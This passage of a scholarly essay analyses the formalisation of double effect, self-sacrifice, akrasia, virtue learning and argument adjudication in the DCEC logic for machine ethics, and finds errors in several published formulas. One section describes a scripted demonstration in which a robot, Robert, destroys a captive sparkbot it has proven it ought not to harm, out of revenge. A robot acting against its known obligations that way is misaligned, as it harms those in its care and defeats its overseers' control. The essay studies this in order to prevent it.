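The conclusion is K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)), meaning that the agent knows it intends χ, and so does intend it. Because of the third premise, the rule doesn't cover an agent that is mistaken about its duty. Such an agent might well form the intention anyway, but DCEC would need another way to derive it. Under a further rule, an agent that intends an action perceives that the action happens, so, as *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* acknowledges, these agents never fail to carry out what they intend.

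An agent in DCEC believes everything that follows from its beliefs, but no published rule makes it intend everything that follows from its intentions. The doctrine depends on this difference, because it requires that an agent can intend an act it believes will kill someone without intending the death.

### The formal conditions

F1 to F4 are the formal versions of C1 to C4. In them, Γ stands for the background formulas, which include the facts of the case and what the agent knows, and σ stands for the situation. Γ ⊢ φ means φ is provable from Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ means it is not. Several of the printed formulas do not match the explanations beside them, and the differences change which acts comply.

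F1 is supposed to express that the act is not forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's preprint prints it as

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).

The part starting with O is a prohibition on doing α, and the ¬ in front turns it into a permission. F1 as printed therefore requires that there be no proof that the act is permitted. A forbidden act meets this requirement if Γ is consistent, and a provably permitted act fails it.

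This can be repaired in two ways. If we delete the first ¬, an act passes unless it is provably forbidden. If we instead change ⊬ to ⊢, an act passes only if it is provably permitted. The published conference version does not settle which repair is right. In a list of what a system must reveal, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give "prohibitions" as ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ). The label fits the first repair, but the formula fits the second. The choice matters when a machine comes across an act nobody has classified, which would pass under the first repair and fail under the second. The informal C1 requires a rank of neutral or better in an ethical hierarchy, which seems to favour the second, stricter repair.

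F2 uses a function μ that gives the value of each fluent at each moment. Good effects have positive values and bad effects have negative ones. For every moment after the act, up to a time horizon H, we add the values of the fluents that the act starts and subtract the values of those it stops. The total must exceed γ. Read literally, F2 does not compare acting with not acting, because it leaves out any harm that the act prevents. The act cannot stop a harm that never started.

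F3a requires a proof that the agent intends at least one good effect, where ending something bad counts as good. F3b requires only that there is no proof that the agent intends a bad one. If Γ contains nothing about an agent's intentions, the agent therefore fails F3a but passes F3b. An agent with one known good intention and several hidden bad ones passes both.

F4 requires that no bad effect within the horizon be a means to a good one. The event calculus has no notion of means, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define a new operator. To test whether effect f is a means to a later effect g, we delete every formula in Γ that mentions anything f mentions and check whether g still comes about. If it does not, f was a means to g. Suppose someone throws a stone and breaks a window. Without the formulas about the stone, the window no longer breaks, so the throwing was a means to the breaking.

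The printed definition deletes the formulas it should keep. In it, ⊙(f) is the set of things mentioned in f, and ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) is the set of formulas in Γ that mention none of them. The test needs this second set, but the definition subtracts it from Γ, which leaves only the formulas that mention at least one of those things. The subtraction also appears to be in the text that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published. F4 has a smaller gap: it requires a proof that f is not a means to g, but the definition covers only proofs that it is. Presumably a failure to prove that f is a means is enough.

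### Two trolley problems

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the conditions on two trolley problems. A runaway trolley on track 1 is heading for two people, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5, who cannot move in time. In scenario 1, the agent can switch the trolley from position 3 on track 1 to the start of track 2, where it will kill a third person, P3. In scenario 2, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills P3. The function μ assigns −1 to a person being dead and 0 to everything else, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

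With these numbers, F2 read literally fails in both scenarios. The act starts one bad fluent, P3's death, and stops none, because P1 and P2 were never dead. Comparing the outcomes with and without the act gives the expected result. If we count each death once, the total is −2 without the act and −1 with it, and the difference of 1 exceeds 0.5. The simulations ran each scenario with and without the act and used the results to compute F2, so the program almost certainly made this comparison. F3a and F4 must also be read as comparisons, since the only good effects here are deaths that don't happen.

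| Scenario | Formulas in Γ | Simulation without the act | Simulation with the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, switching | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s |
| 2, pushing | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s |

The sum in F2 counts a death at every moment after it happens, so earlier deaths weigh more and the result can depend on the horizon. The trolley moves one position per moment. If the agent pushes P3, then P3 is dead at moments 3, 4 and 5. If the agent does nothing, P1 is dead at moments 4 and 5 and P2 at moment 5. With a horizon of 5, the two totals are equal and pushing fails F2, but with a horizon of 6 it passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a longer horizon as giving a stronger version of the doctrine. A longer horizon does make F3b and F4 stronger, because they have more effects to check, but it can make F2 easier to satisfy.

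ShadowProver, the group's theorem prover, checked the remaining conditions. It took 0.57 seconds to verify F1, F3a and F3b for both scenarios together. It then took 0.49 seconds to verify F4 for switching and 0.055 seconds to find that F4 fails for pushing.

Only F4 separates the two acts. Γ contains no prohibition on switching or pushing, so both pass F1. Both prevent two deaths and cause one. The agent's intentions are also the same, because they come from an obligation to save P1 and P2 that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put into Γ. They would have preferred to derive this obligation from more basic premises, but the experiments with human subjects also stipulate the goal. The rule for obligations turns the obligation into an intention that neither P1 nor P2 ever be dead, so even the agent who pushes P3 does not intend P3's death.

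To apply F4, we delete every formula about P3, the only person mentioned in the formula for the bad effect, P3's death. In scenario 1, the agent still throws the switch after the deletion, and P1 and P2 still survive. In scenario 2, the deletion removes the push, so the trolley runs on and kills P1 and P2. P3's death therefore counts as a means only in scenario 2. The definition as printed would permit pushing, because the formulas about P3 alone do not imply that anyone else dies. Since the program rejected pushing, it must have implemented the prose description instead.

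The published rules do not cover one step in the proof of F3a, from the derived intention that neither P1 nor P2 be dead at any moment to the intention that P1 not be dead at some particular moment. A rule that agents intend whatever follows logically from their intentions would safely allow this step. Extending the rule to whatever they believe will follow would make the doctrine forbid switching as well, because the agent at the switch believes that P3 will die.

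The example is also easy in two ways. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, an act that kills 99 people to save 100 satisfies C2 if we count each death once, although the traditional condition requires a proportionately grave reason. C1 is satisfied only because the acts have neutral names, and switching would presumably fail it if Γ contained a general prohibition on killing. Khatchadourian (1988), in *Is the Principle of Double Effect Morally Acceptable?*, objects to the traditional first condition on these grounds. He argues that the principle is meant to justify acts that would otherwise break a rule, so it cannot begin by requiring the act to be good or indifferent in itself.

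### What people judge

One argument for giving machines this doctrine is that people seem to follow it. The main evidence Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite is *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), in which the psychologist Marc Hauser and colleagues had many participants choose between action and inaction in trolley problems. The study used 19 problems and describes four in detail, including the two simulated scenarios, which come first. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the choices fitted the doctrine regardless of the participants' background, their ethical views or the order of the problems.

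But the same paper mentions an exception in the third of the four detailed scenarios, where people judge it permissible to throw a switch even though the harm serves as a means, which double effect does not allow. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect for such cases, which permits using a harm as long as the agent does not intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their version subsumes Kamm's through C4. The obvious way to get Kamm's more permissive verdict is to drop F4, but that would also permit pushing, because the pusher in their model does not intend P3's death and only F4 rules pushing out. To permit the third scenario and still forbid pushing, the logic would need a better account of what agents intend when they choose a means.

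It is also unclear what a match between the doctrine and people's judgments would show. Research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose someone diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track worker. Many of us would want to say that he intended the worker's death, but would not say this of someone who diverted the trolley to save five people, although the two acts have the same structure. If moral judgments shape our descriptions of intentions in this way, those descriptions can't serve as neutral input to a moral test, and a machine would have to get its facts about intentions from another source.

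People may not want robots to follow the rules that people apply to one another. Bertram Malle and colleagues described a dilemma of this kind with either a human or a robot as the central actor, and found that people judged the two differently.

### Trouble with the means operator

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of means "far from perfect". Their example is hitting a window with a bat. The act and its effect both involve the window, so testing the act requires deleting the window along with the bat. The window then doesn't break, but only because it has been deleted. They say the definition still works here but is no longer intuitive.

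However, F4 can give the wrong verdict when the benefit and the harm fall on the same person. Suppose a drug makes a patient nauseous for an hour and then cures her infection. The nausea is plainly a side effect. But the formulas for both effects refer to the patient, and if we delete every formula about her, nothing starts the fluent "cured". The nausea then counts as a means to the cure, and F4 forbids the treatment. If the programmer instead describes the benefit as the end of the fluent "infected", the benefit survives the deletion because there is no longer an infected patient, and F4 permits the treatment. A moral verdict should not depend on this choice of wording, and many ordinary medical decisions involve a benefit and a harm to the same person.

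Philosophers have a related worry about the doctrine itself, which they call the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what an agent intends that calling them side effects seems evasive. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) gives the example of someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at the attacker at close range. Followers of Aquinas would accept that this person can intend only to incapacitate the attacker, while foreseeing that he will die. By the same reasoning, someone who pushes P3 in front of the trolley could claim to need only P3's body on the track, since the trolley would stop even if P3 survived.

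The means operator avoids this excuse because it deletes the person and not just the death. This brings it closer to a revision of the doctrine by the philosopher Warren Quinn than to the traditional version. For Quinn, the more objectionable kind of harm is one that comes from deliberately involving the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, whether or not the harm itself is useful. But the operator does not match Quinn's idea exactly either. The Stanford entry's stock examples give the following results when we apply the operator to them, taking the benefit in each case to fall on someone else:

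| Act | What happens to the good effect if we delete the victim | Means, by the operator? | Means, by the traditional reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical bombing | The military target is still destroyed | No | No |
| Terror bombing | The enemy's resolve does not weaken | Yes | Yes |
| Throwing oneself on a grenade to shield others | The others die in the blast | Yes | No |
| Killing someone who is plotting to kill you | You still survive, because there is no plotter | No | Yes |

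The grenade case shows why the doctrine needs an exception for self-sacrifice. The last case is more worrying because, whenever the victim is the source of the danger, deleting the victim also deletes the danger, and the good effect remains. F4 therefore does not rule out pre-emptive killing. F3b could still do so, but only if Γ includes an intention to kill.

### The counterfactual condition

The 2017 formalisation leaves out C5. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend including it in the doctrine by citing the sixth condition in Khatchadourian's paper, but that condition instead requires that, on the best evidence available to the agent, no other practicable means would achieve the good end with less harm. C5 combines this idea with a wish, since it describes an agent who would rather things were different and then adds "that is, the action is unavoidable". The wish and the unavoidability are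 independent, because an agent can regret an avoidable act or be content with an unavoidable one.

Khatchadourian does not endorse the principle even with his condition added. He argues that without it the principle would permit needless harm, and that with it the agent's intentions no longer make a difference, because the agent chooses whatever a consequentialist would. Defenders of the doctrine need not accept the second claim, because a consequentialist would push P3. But the first claim applies directly to F1 to F4. If the switch could also send the trolley down a third, empty track, diverting it onto P3 would still meet all four conditions, since none of them mentions the alternatives. Adding the condition would require quantifying over the other available acts, which DCEC can do.

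The later work on counterfactuals formalises the wish. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* splits C5 in two:

- C5a: The agent desires that the current situation be different.
- C5b: The agent believes that if it were in a different situation, it would not perform the act.

An ordinary "if" does not work for C5b. The agent is not in a different situation, so the "if" part is false and the conditional would be true of any act. The paper therefore adds a new connective, under which "if φ were the case, ψ would be" is provable from Γ if φ is self-contradictory, or if some part of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. For C5a, a situation counts as different if it offers at least one act that is not forbidden and has no bad effects. Proving C5a took about 0.78 seconds and proving C5b 8.378 seconds. On 16 small test problems with 2 to 15 premises each, proving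 a counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average.

The definition is too permissive, however, because it accepts any part of Γ that is consistent with the antecedent and, together with it, proves the consequent. Take the paper's example, "If John had gone to the doctor, John would not be sick now." Suppose Γ contains three facts: John did not go, John is sick, and if John goes to the doctor he is not sick. If we keep only the third fact and add that he went, it follows that he is not sick. But we could instead keep only the second fact, that he is sick, which is consistent with his having gone. So the definition also makes it true that if John had gone to the doctor, he would still be sick.

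The same thing can happen with C5b. If the agent believes it is about to throw the switch, we can keep that belief, discard the rest, and prove that the agent believes it would throw the switch in a harmless situation too. A proof of C5b is therefore weak evidence that the agent has the attitude C5 describes. The older theories that the paper sets aside are meant to avoid this by restricting which facts can be kept, or by considering only the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. The paper's general theorems also assume that adding premises never removes a conclusion, which is not true of the default reasoning DCEC uses for events.

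Counterfactuals enter the doctrine before C5. F2 depends on what would have happened without the act, and F4 on whether the good effect would have come about without the victim. The program checks both without a counterfactual operator, by changing the set of formulas and running the reasoning again. This works because the program itself makes the comparison, but in C5b the comparison is part of what the agent believes, so the logic must have a formula for it.

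### Judging other agents and other systems

A similar limit applies to the doctrine as a whole. Each of F1 to F4 uses formulas of DCEC, but the statement that an act complies with the doctrine is not itself a formula of DCEC, because its definition refers to what is and isn't provable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would like to be able to write "a knows that b knows that c's action is sanctioned", and they concede that this could be hard. They could easily add a symbol for compliance, but reasoning with it inside K is difficult, since a logic that can express statements about its own proofs needs careful handling. Until someone solves this, a program can certify an act from outside, but a robot in the scene cannot represent that its colleague's act was justified, or that a bystander mistakenly thinks it was not.

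Using the doctrine to check a system built another way raises a more practical problem, which is finding out what the system intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars with the same utility function, one of which has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. The cars' behaviour and utilities are the same in this case, but only the act of the car without that intention complies with the doctrine.

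They argue that intentions cannot always be worked out from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, yet few intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. They conclude that a complete black box is impossible to verify. Having the system state its intentions would mean relying on its honesty. Their minimum, the gray box requirement, is that one can establish at any time what the system intends and what it is prohibited from doing.

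They sketch how two kinds of system might meet this requirement. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a given goal, so its intention is the goal. They define one effect as a means to another if the first is a precondition of an action in the plan and a later action produces the second. This definition seems to include some effects that are not means and exclude some that are. Suppose a care robot wakes a patient, asks her a question, and then waters the plants. Her being awake is a precondition of the question, and the watering comes later, so waking her counts as a means to watering the plants. If the robot instead wakes her and gives her a pill, waking her does not count as a means to her having taken it, because the action that requires her to be awake is the same one that produces the result.

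The other kind of system is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that maximises reward without seeing the full state of the world. Such an agent has no aim except reward, and its states have no parts that could be good or bad effects. The proposal is to break the states into variables and specify goal states. The checker could then read the variables and goals, but the goals would reveal the system's intentions only if they guided its actions.

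### Requirements met and missed

DCEC meets R1 and R4 for this doctrine. The trolley proofs use the obligation, intention and belief operators, and the formal conditions refer to all or some of an act's effects. Quantifiers are needed to state the doctrine in general, or with the infinite horizon that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest, although in a case with three people and a short horizon one could list every effect instead. DCEC also meets R2, but the simulations barely test it because every attitude in them belongs to the same moment. They do not test R3 at all.

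The reasoner handles arithmetic and causation through a separate event-calculus simulation, whose results feed into F2. It checks a proposed act but does not search for the best one. It can explain a verdict by producing a proof, except where a condition depends on the absence of a proof. F3b is such a condition, so when the reasoner clears an agent of bad intentions, it has no proof to support that finding.

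The doctrine also needs things that the list leaves out. C5 requires counterfactuals inside beliefs, and the operator added to DCEC for this purpose is not yet reliable. C4 requires a relation of means, which is more specific than the built-in theory of causation on the list. The operator that supplies this relation fails when the victim is also the beneficiary or the threat. Certifying that an agent would comply in every situation requires quantifying over formulas, which goes beyond R4 as DCEC implements it. F1 to F4 also cannot express uncertainty, so they treat an act that will certainly kill someone the same as one that might, unless the programmer builds the difference into the values.

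## Self-sacrifice, weakness of will and virtue

The 2019 list includes R3, the requirement for beliefs about oneself, because double effect makes an exception for self-sacrifice, which lets a soldier throw herself on a grenade to shield others. Under Govindarajulu and colleagues' revised condition C4, an agent a may not use bad effects as a means "unless a knows that the bad effects are confined to only a itself".

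### Who is on the track

Suppose a trolley is heading for five people. Dana, a railway worker, is watching the line on a tablet and can press a button to steer the trolley into a person whose body will stop it. That person is Dana herself, filmed from behind, but she doesn't realise this. She presses the button, knowing that the person will die and that nobody else will be hurt. As far as she knows, she is killing a stranger to save five people, which C4 forbids. The harm falls on her alone, but she doesn't know that, so the exception should not cover her.

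In a logic that allows substitution after "knows that", Dana would be excused. She knows that the person on the track will be the only victim, and Dana is the person on the track, so it would follow that she knows Dana will be the only victim. DCEC forbids this substitution, but that is not enough. Suppose Dana has also lost her memory, and a caption on the screen names the figure as Dana. She now knows, without substitution, that Dana will be the only victim, but she still does not know that she herself will be.

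The opposite mistake is also possible. Dana might forget her name, then see the trolley coming and stay in its way to save the others. This is real self-sacrifice, but a logic that can refer to her only as "Dana" cannot express what she knows.

| What Dana knows | Should the exception apply? | Names, with substitution | Names, without substitution | A symbol for "she herself" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
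| The person on the screen will be the only victim | No | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Dana will be the only victim, but not that she is Dana | No | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| She herself will be the only victim, but not that she is Dana | Yes | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |

DCEC has such a symbol. The lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola 2019) reproduce its syntax, in which a function written as a star turns any agent a into a*, meaning a as a thinks of itself. The exception then requires a to know that the bad effects fall only on a*. The idea behind the symbol goes back to the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, whose 1966 study of the pronoun "he" in reports of self-knowledge is among the classic sources that Feit and Capone discuss.

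The published rules carry the star from premises to conclusions but do not specify how a* relates to a. The two refer to the same individual, but a* = a must be added as a fact about the case, which the agent may or may not know, and not as an axiom. DCEC's agents know everything that is provable from the axioms alone, so if a* = a were an axiom, every agent would know it and could substitute one term for the other, which would undo the distinction between them.

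One of the two rule lists in the slides has a worse problem. It says that an agent who believes A also believes B whenever "if A then B" is true. An ordinary conditional is true whenever its second part is true, so an agent with any belief would believe every truth that the program could prove. Dana, for example, would realise at once that she was on the track. The other list avoids this by requiring the agent to believe the conditional as well.

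### What people think of self-sacrifice

The doctrine's defenders appeal to ordinary moral judgment, so it matters whether people make the same exception. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015) reports three studies of this question. In the first, 122 students in India and the United States each rated four dilemmas in which one death would save several people. The death was either a side effect, as when someone throws a switch to divert a trolley, or a means, as when someone falls from a footbridge into the trolley's path. The victim was either the person deciding or somebody else.

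The second study used seven dilemmas and 422 students, most of them Iranian, and added versions where the victim was a close relative. The third study recruited 186 people online and used only the footbridge dilemma, with a drawing and a description from either the actor's or an observer's viewpoint.

| Case | Sacrificing oneself | Sacrificing another person | Sacrificing a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
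| Study 1, switch (scale 1 to 6) | 3.87 | 3.98 | |
| Study 1, footbridge (1 to 6) | 3.78 | 3.31 | |
| Study 2, all dilemmas (−3 to 3) | 0.82 | −0.14 | −0.67 |
| Study 3, footbridge, actor's viewpoint (1 to 6) | 4.44 | 3.47 | |

The first study fits the revised C4 well. Whether the victim was oneself made a difference only where the death was a means, and the effect was small. The second study supports limiting the exception to the agent. A parent who gives up a child suffers a terrible loss, but people disapproved of sacrificing a relative even more than of sacrificing a stranger. Sachdeva and colleagues report that this pattern did not differ between countries. However, the statistic they print for that comparison, F(2, 578) = 4.16, would normally count as significant, so there is probably a misprint.

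The third study is less favourable, because people preferred self-sacrifice only when they saw the scene from the actor's viewpoint. C4 makes the exception for any agent, so a robot judging a colleague's self-sacrifice would be more lenient than these observers were. A reviewer suggested that the observer's viewpoint might simply have made the scene less upsetting. The studies do not test the word "knows" in the exception, since none of them included a decision-maker who was mistaken about who the victim was.

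The exception may also be too broad. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that people would probably regard a healthy soldier who donated all his organs to save his comrades as an aberration rather than a hero. The revised C4 does not distinguish him from the soldier with the grenade. But if the programmer counts a family's grief among the bad effects, the exception will hardly ever apply to anyone with a family.

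### Acting against one's own judgment

The definition of akrasia, or weakness of will, refers throughout to the agent's view of itself, although akrasia involves no special exception for oneself. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014) formalised it in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*. They hold that only persons can be fully akratic, because that requires consciousness, but that a robot could have an "intellectual" version. They worry about a military robot that knows it ought not to execute prisoners but does so anyway, out of revenge.

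The definition concerns a forbidden act f at time t₁ and an obligatory act o at time t₂. In the table below, does(a*, f, t₁) is short for "a itself does f at t₁", and Φ is the condition under which the duty holds.

| | In words | In DCEC |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | a believes that it ought to do o | B(a, now, O(a*, t₂, Φ, does(a*, o, t₂))) |
| D2 | a desires to do f | D(a, now, does(a*, f, t₁)) |
| D3 | Doing f rules out doing o | does(a*, f, t₁) → ¬does(a*, o, t₂) |
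| D4 | a knows this | K(a, now, D3) |
| D5 | The desire overrides the belief | I(a, t₁, does(a*, f, t₁)) ∧ ¬I(a, t₁, does(a*, o, t₂)) |
| D6 | a does f | does(a*, f, t₁) |
| D7 | a does f because of the desire | D6 is provable with D2 among the premises, but not without it |
| D8 | Later, a believes that it ought to have done o | B(a, t₃, O(a*, t₂, Φ, does(a*, o, t₂))) |

D1 and D8 place an obligation inside a belief, and in both the star marks that the agent believes the obligation is its own. Suppose a robot believes that the robot on guard duty ought to stay with the prisoner, but doesn't realise that it is the one on duty. If it wanders off, it is ignorant, not weak-willed. D5 represents only the result of the struggle between desire and judgment, which is that the agent intends one act and not the other. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that this is "purely mechanical". D7 compares what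 is provable from two sets of premises, so it is not a DCEC formula and cannot appear inside a belief. The agent can therefore regret what it did, but it cannot believe that it acted from weakness.

The time indices of R2 are also needed to distinguish two kinds of weakness of will. Daniel Thero, one of the paper's co-authors, had already drawn this distinction in a 2006 book. In the first kind, which Thero (2024) calls Greek akrasia in *Two Varieties of Akrasia*, desire makes the agent lose sight of its better judgment when it acts. In the second, Augustinian akrasia, the agent keeps that judgment and acts against it. Augustine recalled stealing pears as a boy while fully aware that it was wrong, and enjoying it for that reason. The two kinds differ only in what the agent believes at t₁, so a logic without times on its beliefs could not separate them.

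The 2014 definition is meant to capture the Augustinian kind. But D1 and D4 concern what the agent believes while reasoning, D8 concerns what it believes afterwards, and none of the eight conditions specifies what it believes at t₁.

The rules that the group published later settle this, but unhelpfully. Under them, agents never lose a belief, so the agent still believes at t₁ that it ought to do o. This excludes the kind of Greek akrasia in which the agent loses that belief. It also makes D8 follow from D1, so regret adds nothing to the definition. But Augustinian akrasia then conflicts with the rule that derives intentions from obligations. If the agent has the duty, believes that it does, and believes that Φ holds when the duty falls due, it intends to do o. DCEC's agents always do what they intend, so it would do o as well as f, which D3 rules out. Under these rules, an agent could be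 weak-willed only about a duty that it did not really have, or whose condition it did not believe to hold. Modelling ordinary temptation would require dropping the rule about intentions or allowing exceptions to it.

Bringsjord and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a small humanoid robot called Robert. In the story, Robert starts out as a rescue robot with a self-defence module, and his handlers later add a module for managing prisoners. Small wheeled "sparkbots" have knocked him over and injured him in the past, leaving him with a desire to destroy them. He is ordered to hold any sparkbot he finds. In one sequence he captures a sparkbot, proves that he ought not to destroy it, and destroys it anyway. In the other he resists, because ethical reasoning built into his operating system controls what the modules can do. The self-defence module is harmless by itself, and the handlers believed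 the prisoner module was too, so checking modules one at a time is not enough. The demonstration followed a prepared story and did not test whether robots tend to behave this way.

### Learning virtue from an exemplar

Virtue ethics evaluates people's characters before their acts. On many versions, the best act is the one a virtuous person would perform. A programmer can do little with this without knowing who is virtuous and what such people do. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) addressed this problem in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, using a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. In her view, we learn what "honest" means as we learn what "water" means, by being shown samples rather than given a definition. For honesty, the samples are exemplars, people we pick out because we admire them. Learning from exemplars is one of five themes that *Artificial virtuous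 agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) identifies in research on virtuous machines. Others include treating virtue as a skill and modelling moral thought with neural networks.

The formalisation has four steps:

1. Admiration. Agent a admires an act by b if a is emotionally responsive at the time and believes that a ≠ b, that the act's total utility is positive, and that it has no bad effects.
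2. Exemplars. A learner treats someone as an exemplar after admiring them at least n times.
3. Traits. An agent has a type of action as a trait if, in at least m situations that offered alternatives, it performed that type of action in a large fraction of them. (The paper prints this fraction as much greater than 1, presumably by mistake.)
4. Learning. The learner collects the situations in which the exemplar showed the trait, generalises from them, and links the result to the action.

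For the last step, Govindarajulu and colleagues suggest anti-unification, which replaces the parts where examples differ with a variable. From "Jill likes Jack" and "Jill likes Jim", it produces "Jill likes x". In their worked example, an honest market seller says "broken" when an item is broken and "unbroken" when it is unbroken. The learner acquires the pair ⟨holds(x, t), happens(utter(x), t)⟩, which is supposed to mean that one should always report the item's state correctly.

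But x can stand for any fluent, not just the state of an item. Taken literally, this means the learner has acquired the habit of announcing every fact, including the customers' illnesses and debts. The pair also leaves out belief. An honest seller who wrongly thinks a clock works will say that it works, and is still honest. The learner should acquire the habit of saying what it itself believes, and this requires a de se belief. Similarly, someone who learns generosity by watching a generous person has to give away their own money, not the exemplar's. Much of what exemplars do has this form, so a learner needs to turn "she does this with what is hers" into "I do this with what is mine".

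The belief that a ≠ b, which separates admiration from pride, should also use the star. As printed, it uses the agent's ordinary name. A robot that had forgotten its name could therefore recognise itself in a recording and still admire itself, if it believed that the rescuer on the screen was not the robot with that name.

The condition that an admired act have no bad effects is a more serious flaw. The soldier's death is a bad effect of throwing herself on the grenade. The revised C4 would permit her act, but nobody in this model could admire it, even though heroes are among Zagzebski's standard exemplars. Requiring only that the good effects outweigh the bad ones would fix this, but would bring the definition even closer to consequentialism. Govindarajulu and colleagues raise the same worry about Thomas Hurka's earlier formal theory, which defines virtue as loving what is good and hating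 what is bad. The worry also applies to their own account, because it uses utilities to determine which acts are admirable. They leave open where the utilities come from.

Nothing ensures that the learner picks up the right habits, either. Once it has identified an exemplar, it may learn any of that person's traits, including ones unrelated to why the person is admired, such as a brave firefighter's smoking.

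Govindarajulu and colleagues worked through the market example by hand and presented no program. They describe the lack of realistic examples as a bottleneck. A later paper, *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018), adds the requirement that the learner need only a few observations. It also suggests a reason for wanting such machines: people might find an agent with stable traits easier to understand and predict.

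### Reports about other agents' beliefs

Modeling admiration requires placing a judgment about another agent's act inside a belief, but not representing the other agent's own beliefs. A machine must represent those too when it has to act on what others tell it. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) imagine a military squad deciding whether to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack, but civilians may also be inside. An adjudicating program has to judge whether destroying the building satisfies double effect, and the only clause in doubt is C2, which requires that the act do enough good.

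The program's sources disagree. A high-altitude drone detects nobody, so it reports that C2 fails. A faulty low-altitude drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside, which the adjudicator treats as no opinion. Wall-penetrating radar then finds two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. Finally, the squad repairs the low-altitude drone, which shows that the two are civilians and the supposed weapon is a car engine.

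The adjudicator cannot simply add these reports to its own beliefs, because they contradict one another. It instead stores each one as a belief about a belief, such as B(adjudicator, t₁, B(drone, t₀, ¬C2)). Each operator needs its own time, since the adjudicator may still be considering at t₄ what the drone believed at t₀. It then grades its own confidence in a claim on four levels:

- Level 1: it believes that at least one other agent believes the claim.
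- Level 2: it also finds believing the claim more reasonable than having no opinion.
- Level 3: it also finds believing the claim more reasonable than believing the opposite.
- Level 4: it believes that every agent believes the claim.

Bringsjord and colleagues explain "more reasonable" as having more agents on its side, but their formal definition does not count agents. It requires only that, if any agent holds the rival attitude, some agent holds the favoured one. A single believer therefore outweighs any number of opponents. The definition does not reproduce their results for the hospital, and neither does a strict count:

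| After the report from | Published level for "C2 fails" | By the definition | By strict counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty low-altitude drone | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Radar | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Repaired low-altitude drone | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three columns end at level 3, so the adjudicator concludes that the squad may not destroy the building. The verdict seems right, but the reasoning behind it is odd. The two drones agree that C2 fails, but their reasons are incompatible, since one believes the building is empty and the other has seen civilians in it. The adjudicator still counts both drones as support for the same conclusion. The paper's stated aim is to weigh arguments and not just opinions, but these levels depend only on the opinions. Bringsjord and colleagues ran part of the reasoning in ShadowProver and left a fuller implementation to future work.

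Level 1 also requires the adjudicator to believe that the other agent is not itself. Suppose a relay sends the adjudicator's own earlier guess back to it, labelled "command post". If the adjudicator doesn't realise that it is the command post, it will count its own guess as independent support. This is the same confusion as Dana's, except that it distorts the evidence rather than the moral rule.

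### Does every ethical theory need "I"?

These cases show that the need for de se belief goes beyond theories that make exceptions for the agent. Modelling akrasia requires it because akrasia concerns the agent's judgment about its own duty, and modelling virtue requires it because a learner has to apply the exemplar's conduct to itself. Some theories seem not to require it. The utilitarian claim that an act is obligatory if and only if it produces the most happiness doesn't refer to how anyone thinks of themselves, so a program that checks acts from outside could apply it using ordinary names.

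To act on the theory, a machine may also need to know which agent it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* entry discusses the philosopher John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe that he was the one making the mess. Similarly, a robot might prove that unit 7 ought to bring the medicine but fail to bring it because it doesn't know that it is unit 7. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues in the Rensselaer group go further, suggesting that moral competence in a social world requires self-consciousness, since a competent agent knows what it itself ought to do.

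Some philosophers deny that action requires any special first-person belief, and an engineer might agree with them. One could build the robot so that its motors carry out whatever it proves unit 7 ought to do. The name "unit 7" would then work as the robot's "I", with no star in the logic. This is adequate as long as the robot records everything it learns about itself under that name, but information about oneself often arrives in another form. In a demonstration by the RAIR Lab, three robots learn that two of them have received a pill that prevents speech and that the third has received a placebo. When someone asks which pill they received, one robot says that it doesn't know, realises that it has just spoken, and concludes that it got the placebo. It has to recognise the voice as its own before it can use the rules of the game to infer anything about itself.

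R3 therefore seems too strong to require of every logic for ethics. An outside checker needs it only for theories whose verdicts depend on what agents believe about themselves. An agent that acts on any theory needs some way to recognise itself, but a reserved name could replace a special symbol if the designer can guarantee that the agent always knows which name is its own.

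## Utilitarian obligation under choice and ignorance

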